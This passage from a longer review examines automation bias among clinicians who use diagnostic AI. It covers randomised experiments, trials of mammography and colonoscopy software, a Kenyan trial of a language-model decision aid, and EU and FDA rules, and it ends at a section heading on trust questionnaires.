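### Warnings that change with the case

In Skitka's flight task, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction, so it gave students no clue about which instructions were wrong, and it had no detectable effect. In a preprint posted in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested a warning that varies with the case. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three vignettes contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, the same proportion as in the team's first trial.

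The physicians in one arm saw only the recommendations. Those in the other also saw a prompt with two parts:

- The first part stated how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test questions, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes.
- The second part rated the accuracy of the particular recommendation, with a number and a coloured signal. The rating was the average from three language models made by different developers.

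According to the trial registration by Qazi and colleagues, a red signal means that the average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means that it is above this but below 100%, and green means that all three models are fully confident. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, for example, an average rating of 75% would produce a red signal and 90% an orange one.

Physicians who saw the prompt scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The abstract gives this difference only for all six vignettes together, so it is unclear how much the prompt helped when the advice was wrong and whether it did harm when the advice was right.

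If the prompt made no difference on the three vignettes with right advice, it raised scores by an average of about 15 points on the three with wrong advice. If it made physicians doubt right advice and lowered their scores on those vignettes by 3 points, the gain with wrong advice was about 18 points. Such a loss is plausible, since right advice gets an orange signal unless all three models assign it complete confidence. Wrong advice lowered scores by about 23 points per altered case in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, so the prompt may have prevented much of the harm. But the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and recruited different numbers of physicians.

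The benefit could be smaller in practice because the investigators wrote the errors. A language model may easily detect one deliberate mistake in an otherwise sound recommendation. It is less likely to detect a mistake that it would have made itself. One of the three models in the registered plan, GPT-5.1, also wrote the advice. If all three would make the same mistake, the physician would see wrong advice with a green signal, which could be worse than no signal.

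The trial also can't separate the effects of the prompt's two parts. The coloured signal adds information about each case, so it works partly as another opinion, whereas the general accuracy figure is closer to an ordinary warning. Testing each part alone would show whether hospitals need the extra models.

### Costs in time and accuracy

| Change to the workflow | Task tested | Accuracy | Time |
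|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist answers before seeing AI (Fogliato and colleagues) | Detecting findings on X-rays of dogs | 90%, against 91% with immediate advice | Averages of 189 and 191 seconds per image in the two arms |
| Physician answers before seeing AI (Everett and colleagues) | Diagnosis and next steps in written cases | 3 points lower, not significant | 57 seconds longer per case, not significant |
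| Ten-second limit (Rosbach and colleagues) | Estimating tumour-cell percentage with AI | Average error of 12.2 points, against 11.7 | At most ten seconds per image |
| Accuracy ratings and coloured signals (Qazi and colleagues) | Diagnostic reasoning in written cases, half with wrong advice | 7.6 points higher | Not given in the abstract |

Answering first may take longer because the clinician has to consider the case twice. In the language-model trial, physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, which adds up to about 19 minutes over 20 patients. The difference rose to 92 seconds when the investigators excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. They made this comparison after the trial, and all six came from the arm that answered first, so 57 seconds is the safer estimate. The X-ray experiment found no sign of a slowdown, but its radiologists varied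 so much in speed that it could easily have missed one of a minute per image.

These experiments therefore leave the benefits of answering first uncertain. It protected radiologists somewhat from wrong advice but made them slower to accept correct advice, and the software was correct most of the time. It may suit tasks where the software often fails or a wrong answer is especially harmful. The coloured signals are more promising because they could reduce reliance on only the doubtful recommendations, but this depends on the other models identifying them.

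Other designs force people to think before they accept advice, for instance by showing it only on request or making them wait for it to load. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments in which such measures reduced reliance and improved performance but took extra time. The delay matters most when clinicians are already short of time and, if the pathology results are right, giving the AI more weight. Rosbach and colleagues recommend testing these measures under time pressure, which would show whether clinicians still stop to check when checking delays the next case.

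## Studies of training, experience and patient stakes

Researchers often call a clinician "experienced" without saying whether they mean years of practice, skill at the task, or instruction about AI. A family doctor with 25 years of practice may be poor at identifying rashes from photographs, while a resident who has just finished a breast-imaging rotation may read mammograms well but know little about how AI fails. A hospital can teach clinicians about AI in an afternoon and improve their skill with supervised practice, but it can't change how many years they have practiced.

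### Lay people, students and physicians judging skin images

The *Nature Medicine* study of skin images, which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) first described in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared people with very different levels of medical knowledge. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 pictures showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten pictures and wrong about two. The investigators randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of advice, which changed their accuracy as follows:

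| Advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation had the largest effect in both directions. Based on these figures, advice would start to do more harm than good once the AI was wrong on about 37% of pictures with the bare prediction and 39% with the written explanation. Because these thresholds are so close, the explanation seems to have made people follow the AI more without making them much better or worse at telling when it was right. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people even found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

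In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for each picture. Without AI, their first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases, and AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions had no detectable effect on their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to AI errors.

That conclusion is too strong, because the physicians' accuracy was already too low to fall much. Each saw about 2.5 pictures with wrong advice and, at 11.5% accuracy, would have diagnosed only about 0.3 of them correctly without AI. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have kept the same score. The lay people began at about 70%, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy far more.

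In a fairer comparison, 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians. The students followed the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of "deferential" participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students. But Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and had 11.5% accuracy would get two such pictures wrong 78% of the time, and so be classed as deferential.

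The same problem affects the finding that the most deferential people performed worst without AI. People who are bad at the task are more likely to be wrong on those pictures whether or not they follow the advice. Low skill may well encourage deference, but this measure can't distinguish deference from low skill.

Columbia University's report of strong deference among physicians who saw the AI's answer first is based on very few people. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Each combination of explanation and order had only about 19 physicians, so the gap amounts to three or four people. The order had no detectable effect on final accuracy.

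### Autism referrals by clinicians and trainees

A small experiment on autism seems to show a much stronger effect of training. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians and trainees to read the records of four real children and decide whether to refer each for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, software underlined sentences that matched diagnostic criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis.

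| | Completed medical training | Still in training | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 15 of 22 right (68%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 28 of 42 (67%) |
| Software right | 9 of 16 (56%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |
| Software wrong | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40.0%) |

Trainees did well when the software was right but answered incorrectly all four times it was wrong, while fully trained clinicians did slightly better when it was wrong than when it was right. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it depends heavily on those four trainee decisions, and the 95% interval for a score of 0 out of 4 runs up to 49%. An exact test comparing the two groups only on decisions made with wrong advice gives a p-value of about 0.08.

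Those ten decisions concerned only two children, and six were about the same child. A sentence stating that this child had autism had stayed in the record by mistake, while the software suggested that the child did not. Even without the software, only three of six participants answered correctly, so many had apparently overlooked or disregarded the sentence.

Leroy and colleagues suggest that trained clinicians were sceptical of the software, perhaps too sceptical, since they were right in only 56% of decisions when the software was right. With 16 decisions, that could easily be chance. The scoring is also debatable because it compared a decision to refer with an expert's diagnosis. A clinician can sensibly refer a child who turns out not to have autism, since the purpose of the referral is to find out.

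### Why the results on experience conflict

The breast-imaging simulation by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gives clearer evidence that training protects against wrong advice. Wrong risk estimates sharply lowered early-stage residents' accuracy in choosing the next step, but advanced residents chose correctly in 89.3% of readings with wrong estimates and 90.7% with right ones. Median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5 among advanced residents and 3 among early-stage residents, so the advanced group could evidently recognise the errors. But every advanced resident was in the fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast-imaging rotation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rotation from that of general seniority.

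| Study | Task and advice | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | BI-RADS category from mammograms, invented advice | Radiologists by experience | All did worse with wrong advice, the most experienced least |
| Yu and colleagues | Findings on chest X-rays, real AI probabilities | Radiologists by years, specialty and AI use | None reliably predicted who gained from AI |
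| Xu and colleagues | Skin diagnosis, real AI predictions | Physicians and medical students | Students followed the AI more |
| Leroy and colleagues | Autism referral from records, real software suggestions | Clinicians and trainees | Trainees 0 of 4 with wrong advice, clinicians 4 of 6 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Category and next step from written breast reports, planted wrong estimates | Residents by stage | Early-stage residents did much worse with wrong estimates, advanced residents hardly at all |

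These results conflict less than they seem to. The chest X-ray study compared qualified radiologists with one another, so even its least experienced readers knew the task. The breast simulation compared people who were still learning with people who had finished the relevant rotation, and this much larger gap in skill is likely to produce a larger difference in reliance.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Yu and colleagues measured how much each radiologist gained from AI overall. A radiologist who resisted both good and bad advice would show little gain, but would score well in an experiment that counted only responses to wrong advice.

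The kind of error probably matters too. In the breast simulation, the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Someone who knows that a report describes a typical cancer can easily dismiss an estimate of low risk. Experience may help less against a real program's errors, which tend to occur on misleading images. Investigators could test this by measuring each reader's years of practice and unaided accuracy separately, then showing every reader both planted and real errors.

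### Instruction about AI

None of these studies assigned people to more or less training, so better-trained clinicians may have differed in other ways. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned the type of explanation and the order of advice, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues randomly assigned which cases came with wrong estimates. But to study expertise, both teams only compared existing groups, as did Leroy and colleagues.

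The strongest evidence that instruction can work still comes from the simulator experiments, where experiencing an aid's failures in practice made people more careful about that kind of failure. The Lahore trial of ChatGPT's advice, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, could not test the effect of its physicians' AI course because all of them had taken it.

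Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students, who had not yet begun clinical placements, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. All the students heard the lecture, so the results don't show whether it prevented any errors.

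Students who scored lowest before using the chatbot improved the most, though regression to the mean would produce some of that gain. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, a trial of software that drafts medical students' notes, includes the same caution about gains among its weakest students.

Hayden and colleagues also found that students whose accuracy improved or worsened rated the chatbot as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They interpret this as a sign that students could not tell helpful from harmful influence. But anyone who changed their ranking after using the chatbot would probably call it influential. To test whether students could spot harmful advice, the investigators would have to ask them whether they thought each change was an improvement.

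Even good initial training may not be enough if clinicians lose the ability to diagnose without AI after years of working with it, since they need that ability to recognise its mistakes.

### Different decisions about the same patient

The breast simulation also provides evidence that the same person can resist wrong advice on one decision and follow it on another. Residents chose the right BI-RADS category in 93 of 150 readings with wrong AI risk estimates. In about 18 of those 93 readings (19.4%), they still chose the next step that matched the wrong estimate.

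Each of these residents saw each case only once, so they had no earlier decision to change, although Dusunceli Atman and colleagues say they "altered" their management to follow the AI. Some of these choices were probably ordinary mistakes, since residents also chose the wrong next step in 24 of 150 readings with correct estimates.

The paper contrasts the 19.4% with the opposite pattern, a wrong category but the right next step, which it reports in 4.3% of evaluations. It concludes that trainees keep their independence when grading but give it up when deciding what to do. The paper's own totals contradict this. Residents chose the right next step in 101 readings with wrong estimates. If 18 of the 93 readings with the right category had the wrong next step, at most 75 had both right. At least 26 readings must then have combined the right next step with the wrong category, more than the 18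 with the reverse.

Early-stage residents' accuracy fell about 13 points more on the next step than on the category, but this difference is also uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from −8 to 35 points if we treat the two falls as independent. The simulation therefore does not establish that management is generally more vulnerable, but it does support measuring both decisions, because one can be right when the other is wrong.

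Confidence can also change separately from the BI-RADS category. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms alone and then with AI. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that AI changed the category in 9.7% of those readings and the residents' confidence in 19.2%. When only confidence changed, residents usually attributed this to trusting the AI more than their own first judgement. Their reasons for changing the category were more mixed and included having overlooked a finding. A resident who feels surer without looking again may be less likely to ask a colleague for help, which a count of changed categories would not show.

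### How the harm of an error changes the right response

Patient stakes are the harm of a missed diagnosis compared with the harm of a false alarm. A miss might cause a few days of extra discomfort or a preventable death, and a false alarm might lead to an unnecessary scan, biopsy or course of treatment.

Let M be the harm of a miss, F the harm of a false alarm, and p the probability of disease once the clinician has considered both her own reading and the AI's advice. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected harm of p × M. She should therefore act when:

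p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose an AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for two diseases. A clinician thinks a patient has just under a 3% chance of disease, but the AI marks the image. If her errors and the AI's are independent, a mark is nine times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent, so the mark raises the chance to about 20%. The table shows the expected harm for 100 such patients, counting one false alarm as one unit of harm.

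| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a miss | 10 | 2 |
| Probability needed to act | 9% | 33% |
| Expected harm if she follows the marks | 80 | 80 |
| Expected harm if she dismisses the marks | 200 | 40 |

She should follow the AI's marks for disease A and dismiss them for disease B, although the AI is equally accurate on both and the patients are equally likely to be ill.

The clinician's response should reverse when the AI gives an all-clear. If she thinks disease is 69% likely, an all-clear lowers the chance to about 20%. She should still overrule the AI and act for disease A, but accept the all-clear for disease B. She shouldn't be told to trust the AI more for one disease in general, because the better response depends on which way the AI disagrees with her.

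This also complicates the usual measures of reliance. If the clinician follows all 100 marks for disease A, she makes 80 commission errors and has a relative self-reliance of zero, yet she has chosen the less harmful policy. Researchers who count all errors equally would classify her choice as severe automation bias.

The harms in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to put on a single scale. Patients may also disagree about them, for example about how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept to avoid a missed cancer.

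### Responsibility and legal blame

Clinicians also face consequences of their own, which may differ from the patient's. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether statements about responsibility change how physicians use AI. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four arms and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each arm. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then revise the diagnosis.

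Physicians in one arm saw no statement about responsibility. Those in other arms read either that they were fully responsible or that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. In the "dynamic" arm, physicians saw a reminder of their accountability when they disagreed with the AI.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
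| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Dynamic responsibility raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with the arm that had no responsibility statement (p = 0.004). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. Equal sharing gave the lowest accuracy, but it did not differ significantly from the arm with no statement (p = 0.07).

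Physicians revised their diagnoses more often under equal and dynamic responsibility than in the other two arms. Accuracy was lowest under one of these two conditions and highest under the other, possibly because physicians differed in which advice they accepted. But Liu and Wu don't report GPT-5.2's error rate on the ten cases or separate responses to right and wrong advice, so the trial can't show whether dynamic responsibility reduced automation bias.

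It also can't show that responsibility caused the improvement, because the dynamic arm differed from the others in both the division of responsibility and the timing of the reminder. A message at each disagreement reading only "check this case again" might have worked as well. Adding an arm with that neutral message would separate the two explanations.

The confidence results are harder to interpret. The gap of 0.040 probably compares averages, because a gap that small on individual cases would mean that physicians were almost certain whenever they were right and had almost no confidence whenever they were wrong. Averaging would allow overconfidence on some cases to cancel out underconfidence on others.

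Responsibility in this trial was hypothetical, and no physician risked being sued. In a 2026 mock-juror study in *Nature Health*, about 75% of jurors found a breach of duty when the clinician had read the case once, compared with 53% after two readings. A second reading could therefore offer clinicians some legal protection, which may be a reason to prefer it even if it adds little to accuracy. However, the study did not measure how clinicians use AI.

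### How few studies vary severity

None of the clinical experiments described so far varied only how serious an error would be while keeping the image and the AI's advice the same. The veterinary X-ray study compared findings that needed immediate care with other findings, but the two groups also differed in how clearly they appeared on the image.

The breast simulation comes close to testing the effect of patient stakes, because following a wrong estimate could mean a missed cancer in a malignant case and an unnecessary biopsy in a benign one. Wrong estimates lowered early-stage residents' accuracy on the next step from 92% to 48% in malignant cases and from 76% to 48% in benign ones. In a model that included both groups of residents, the odds of following a wrong estimate were 1.13 times as high in benign cases as in malignant ones, but the 95% interval, 0.44 to 2.91, leaves room for a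 large effect in either direction. The residents also did not know which cases were malignant, so they may have expected similar harm in both.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compared a medical setting with a less serious one, but they studied lay people's opinions of experts. They asked 166 participants to imagine being patients while watching a technician scan for a blood clot in a deep vein, then compared their ratings with those of 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising. Mistakes lowered opinions of the expert in both settings, with no systematic difference between the two. Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to stakes, because medicine and academic advising differ in many ways besides the harm of an error.

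Investigators could test the effect of patient stakes directly by showing every physician the same chest X-ray, with a possible small pneumothorax and the same AI mark. Some physicians would read that the patient was about to go home, and others that the patient was about to go on a ventilator, which can turn a small pneumothorax into an emergency. Physicians should be more willing to follow the mark in the second case, so the investigators would need to score decisions by expected harm as well as by whether the mark was right.

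## Observation of diagnostic AI in routine care

In a hospital, mistakes can harm real patients, clinicians use the same software for months, and nobody plants errors in the advice. Software logs and patient records can show whether a clinician opened an alert, accepted or dismissed it, and then changed her report. But many products display the advice together with the case, so the records don't show what she would have decided alone. The true diagnosis may take months or years to emerge, and for many patients nobody ever confirms it.

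### Why an acceptance rate is hard to interpret

Suppose software marks 1,000 X-rays and 950 of the marks are right. In one hospital, radiologists check every mark and dismiss only the 50 wrong ones. In another, they barely look and dismiss one mark in twenty at random. Both hospitals have an acceptance rate of 95%, but the second accepts about 48 wrong marks and dismisses about 48 right ones.

The acceptance rate also includes marks that match what the clinician had already seen, and she may click "accept" only to clear the screen or because she fears litigation.

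Low acceptance rates are just as ambiguous. In Sánchez's example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, only 12% of alerts were correct. Clinicians who acted on 12 of every 100 such alerts may have picked out exactly the 12 patients with sepsis, or they may have chosen at random, in which case they would have acted on only one or two of those patients.

Acting on every alert could also be reasonable. If 12% of alerts are correct, acting on them all does less harm than ignoring them all when a missed case of sepsis is more than about seven times as bad as an unnecessary response. That is probably true if the response is a blood test, but may not be if it is a course of powerful antibiotics. A useful log would therefore record what the clinician did as well as whether she responded.

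Sepsis records may include treatment that a doctor ordered before the alert appeared because she already suspected sepsis. The alert did not influence those decisions, and comparing the times of the order and the alert would identify many of them. Early antibiotics can also stop an infection before it meets the definition of sepsis, so a correct alert may look like a false alarm in the records.

### An alert after a normal reading

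Records from German breast screening are more informative, because an alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged the mammogram normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman for tests.

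For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used a viewer with AI. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal" in advance. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious mammograms normal, the viewer marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged the mammogram normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
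| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
| Breast cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. Of the accepted alerts, 19% led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 5% of all examinations that went to a consensus conference in the AI group, so they were well worth discussing by the programme's usual standard. Accepting an alert did not commit anyone to a biopsy, and about half of the accepted cases ended without a recall.

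Calculating relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) requires one figure missing from the counts, the number of cancers among the 1,156 rejected alerts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate this after two to three years of follow-up. In 204 of the accepted cases, the radiologist had missed a cancer and then followed correct advice. In the other 873, she gave up a first judgement that was apparently right. If the rejected alerts included no cancers, RAIR would be 1.00 and RSR 0.57. If they included 100, RAIR would fall to 0.67 but RSR only to 0.55. The follow-up will therefore mainly show whether radiologists rejected good advice. If it finds more than about 60 cancers, the rejected alerts would have yielded cancers at least as often as ordinary conference cases.

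Eisemann and colleagues state that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. That may be too strong, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram and could have flagged some of the cancers. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never cause harm. An alert that finds one counts as correct but does not necessarily benefit the woman.

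The opposite risk is that the "normal" tag will lead radiologists to look less carefully. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The shorter reading time may be sensible if the tagged mammograms were easier. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias from the tag may even help by discouraging unnecessary recalls. The unadjusted counts don't support this, since radiologists recalled 1.2% of women with tagged mammograms in the AI group and 1.1% in the control group.

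Radiologists found fewer cancers among the tagged mammograms in the AI group (20 in 154,891 examinations) than in the control group (25 in 107,164). At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The gap could reflect omission errors like those with older mammography software, but the numbers are small. The groups may also have differed, because radiologists chose the viewer for each examination, sometimes after seeing the tag in their worklist, and some used the AI viewer mainly for tagged cases.

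This choice also complicates the main result, because statistical adjustment for the radiologists and the tag can't rule out other differences between the groups. After that adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with similar recall rates.

### What a randomised screening trial adds

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also supported the radiologists' decisions. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

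| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last round. They are a good test of a screening programme because they include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. The interval cancer rate with AI met the trial's standard of being no more than 20% higher than the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher.

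The trial is strong evidence that this way of screening works, but it cannot show how radiologists relied on the software. Using AI changed both the number of radiologists and the information they saw, and the comparison does not include their judgements before and after they saw the software's advice. Suppose the software helped radiologists find 30 more cancers but led them to overlook 10 unmarked ones they would otherwise have seen. Sensitivity would still rise, and the trial would show only the net gain of 20.

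Investigators could look for those 10 by having radiologists re-examine the original mammograms of women in both arms who had interval cancers, without telling the radiologists which arm each mammogram came from. The investigators would also run the software on the control arm's mammograms. An excess of visible but unmarked cancers in the AI arm would suggest omission errors. Even then, the result would apply to early use of the tool, since the trial covered only one screening round, a limitation reported in AJMC.

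### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and software can draw a box around possible polyps on the live image. The best-known studies of the software's long-term effects measured how doctors performed when it was off, so they tested for deskilling, a loss of unaided ability. They did not test for automation bias, which occurs while the software is giving advice or failing to give it.

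Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at several Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

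In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after its removal. With AI, the seven inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of procedures, up from 31.9% before. The six experienced doctors showed no significant change.

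| | Polish study | Norwegian study |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Experienced | 7 inexperienced, 6 experienced |
| Unaided procedures | 795 before AI, 648 after its introduction | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after its removal |
| AI use during the later period | On other patients | None |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Change in unaided detection | 28.4% to 22.4% | Inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3%; experienced: 28.3% to 27.2% |

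Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference between the first and last phases in either group. They suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in their doctors, patients and outcomes.

The Norwegian and Polish findings conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also classify individual doctors as "deskilled" or "upskilled", but these labels mean little because, with 100 procedures per phase, chance alone could easily move a doctor's rate by 10 percentage points.

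Both studies also have confounders. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) points out that the number of colonoscopies in the Polish study rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so fatigue or haste might explain the fall. The patients may also have differed between the two periods.

In Norway, the inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill due to AI. Their later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more likely to be found. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. A randomised comparison of doctors who keep using AI with doctors who stop would avoid most of these problems.

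Neither study measured automation bias. To do so, investigators would need to find out which polyps the software had failed to mark, for example by having another doctor repeat the examination immediately. They could then compare how often doctors missed unmarked polyps with the software on and off.

### Better diagnoses without clearly better outcomes

A 2026 trial in Kenya is a rare study of how clinicians respond to a language model while treating real patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. For those assigned to use it, GPT-4o checked the patient's record as they filled it in and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red indicating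 a critical concern.

Six family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations. The odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the model as without it, and the odds for treatment plans were similar. However, the reviewers judged what clinicians had written, and clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes more than in the clinicians' thinking.

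Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model, but the 95% interval (0.55 to 1.08) is consistent with no effect. The adjustment reverses the direction because some clinics had very different numbers of patients in the two arms. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Many primary care patients also recover regardless of the diagnosis.

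The physicians separately reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

| Clinician's response to the alert | Alerts | Response judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 |

Clinicians seem to have relied on these alerts too little. The reviewers found 214 unjustified refusals but only 15 unjustified cases of full compliance. Partial compliance is harder to classify because the clinician may have kept the wrong part of the advice.

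The review also covered only red alerts. If the model showed green for a wrong diagnosis and the clinician felt reassured, that omission error would not appear in these figures. Reviewing a sample of green signals would test for it.

### Measuring over-reliance in service

A hospital could adapt the German design by having the software withhold its advice on a random sample of cases until the clinician enters a provisional answer. Once those cases have a reference diagnosis, the hospital could calculate RAIR and RSR for each condition. In the earlier worked example, a useful estimate for condition B took about 800 cases, so a hospital that sampled 5% of cases would need about 16,000 in total. Asking for an answer first may also change how clinicians use the advice.

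Another way to obtain an unaided judgement is to use AI as a separate reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* also describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI result, and cases with high AI scores went to a consensus conference. Researchers can use this design to study how the conference responds to AI, but not how radiologists would read with the software's marks in front of them.

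Audits also need to include cases in which the clinician and the software agreed, because reviewing only disagreements would miss errors that both made. Reviewers who don't know either answer could reread a random sample of these cases. If they find no missed disease in 600 films that both had called normal, the true miss rate among such films is probably below 0.5%.

An overall figure can hide poor performance on a rare condition. If 1% of films show a pneumothorax, a sample of 600 contains only about six, too few to estimate what share the clinician and software miss together. Auditors could add films from patients who had a chest CT soon afterwards, which would supply more cases and a better reference diagnosis. Those patients are likely to be sicker than average, so auditors should report the results for these added films separately.

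Later follow-up can reveal errors that rereading cannot, for example when a patient has an interval cancer or receives the correct diagnosis on a return visit. Hospitals should record the software version with each decision, because clinicians may rely on the AI differently after an update. The product in the German study went through ten updates, three of which changed the AI models.

### Automation bias in EU and US rules

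Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article defines automation bias as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output, and gives particular attention to systems that inform human decisions. It does not specify an acceptable level of over-reliance or a way to measure it. The flight-simulator experiment on training suggests that awareness alone may not achieve much.

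The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) contains the current, non-binding US recommendations on which programs count as medical devices. The FDA issued it on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. According to *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm AGG, the FDA warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to rely too heavily on software's recommendations, especially when time is short, and continues to regulate software for time-critical decisions as a device.

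Another summary, JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, reports that the 2026 revision removed automation bias and urgency from the discussion of whether software merely supports a clinician's decision. These accounts are compatible because the FDA no longer treats automation bias as a factor in that test but still cites it as a reason for clinicians to review the software's output themselves.

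## Questionnaires and interviews about trust

Hospital records can show that a clinician dismissed an alert, but not whether she doubted the software, had already ruled out the disease or was in a hurry. Investigators have to ask clinicians what they think of a diagnostic assistant. Most of the questions are about the software as a whole, so the answers reveal little about whether clinicians trust it for the right tasks and conditions.

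### General scales

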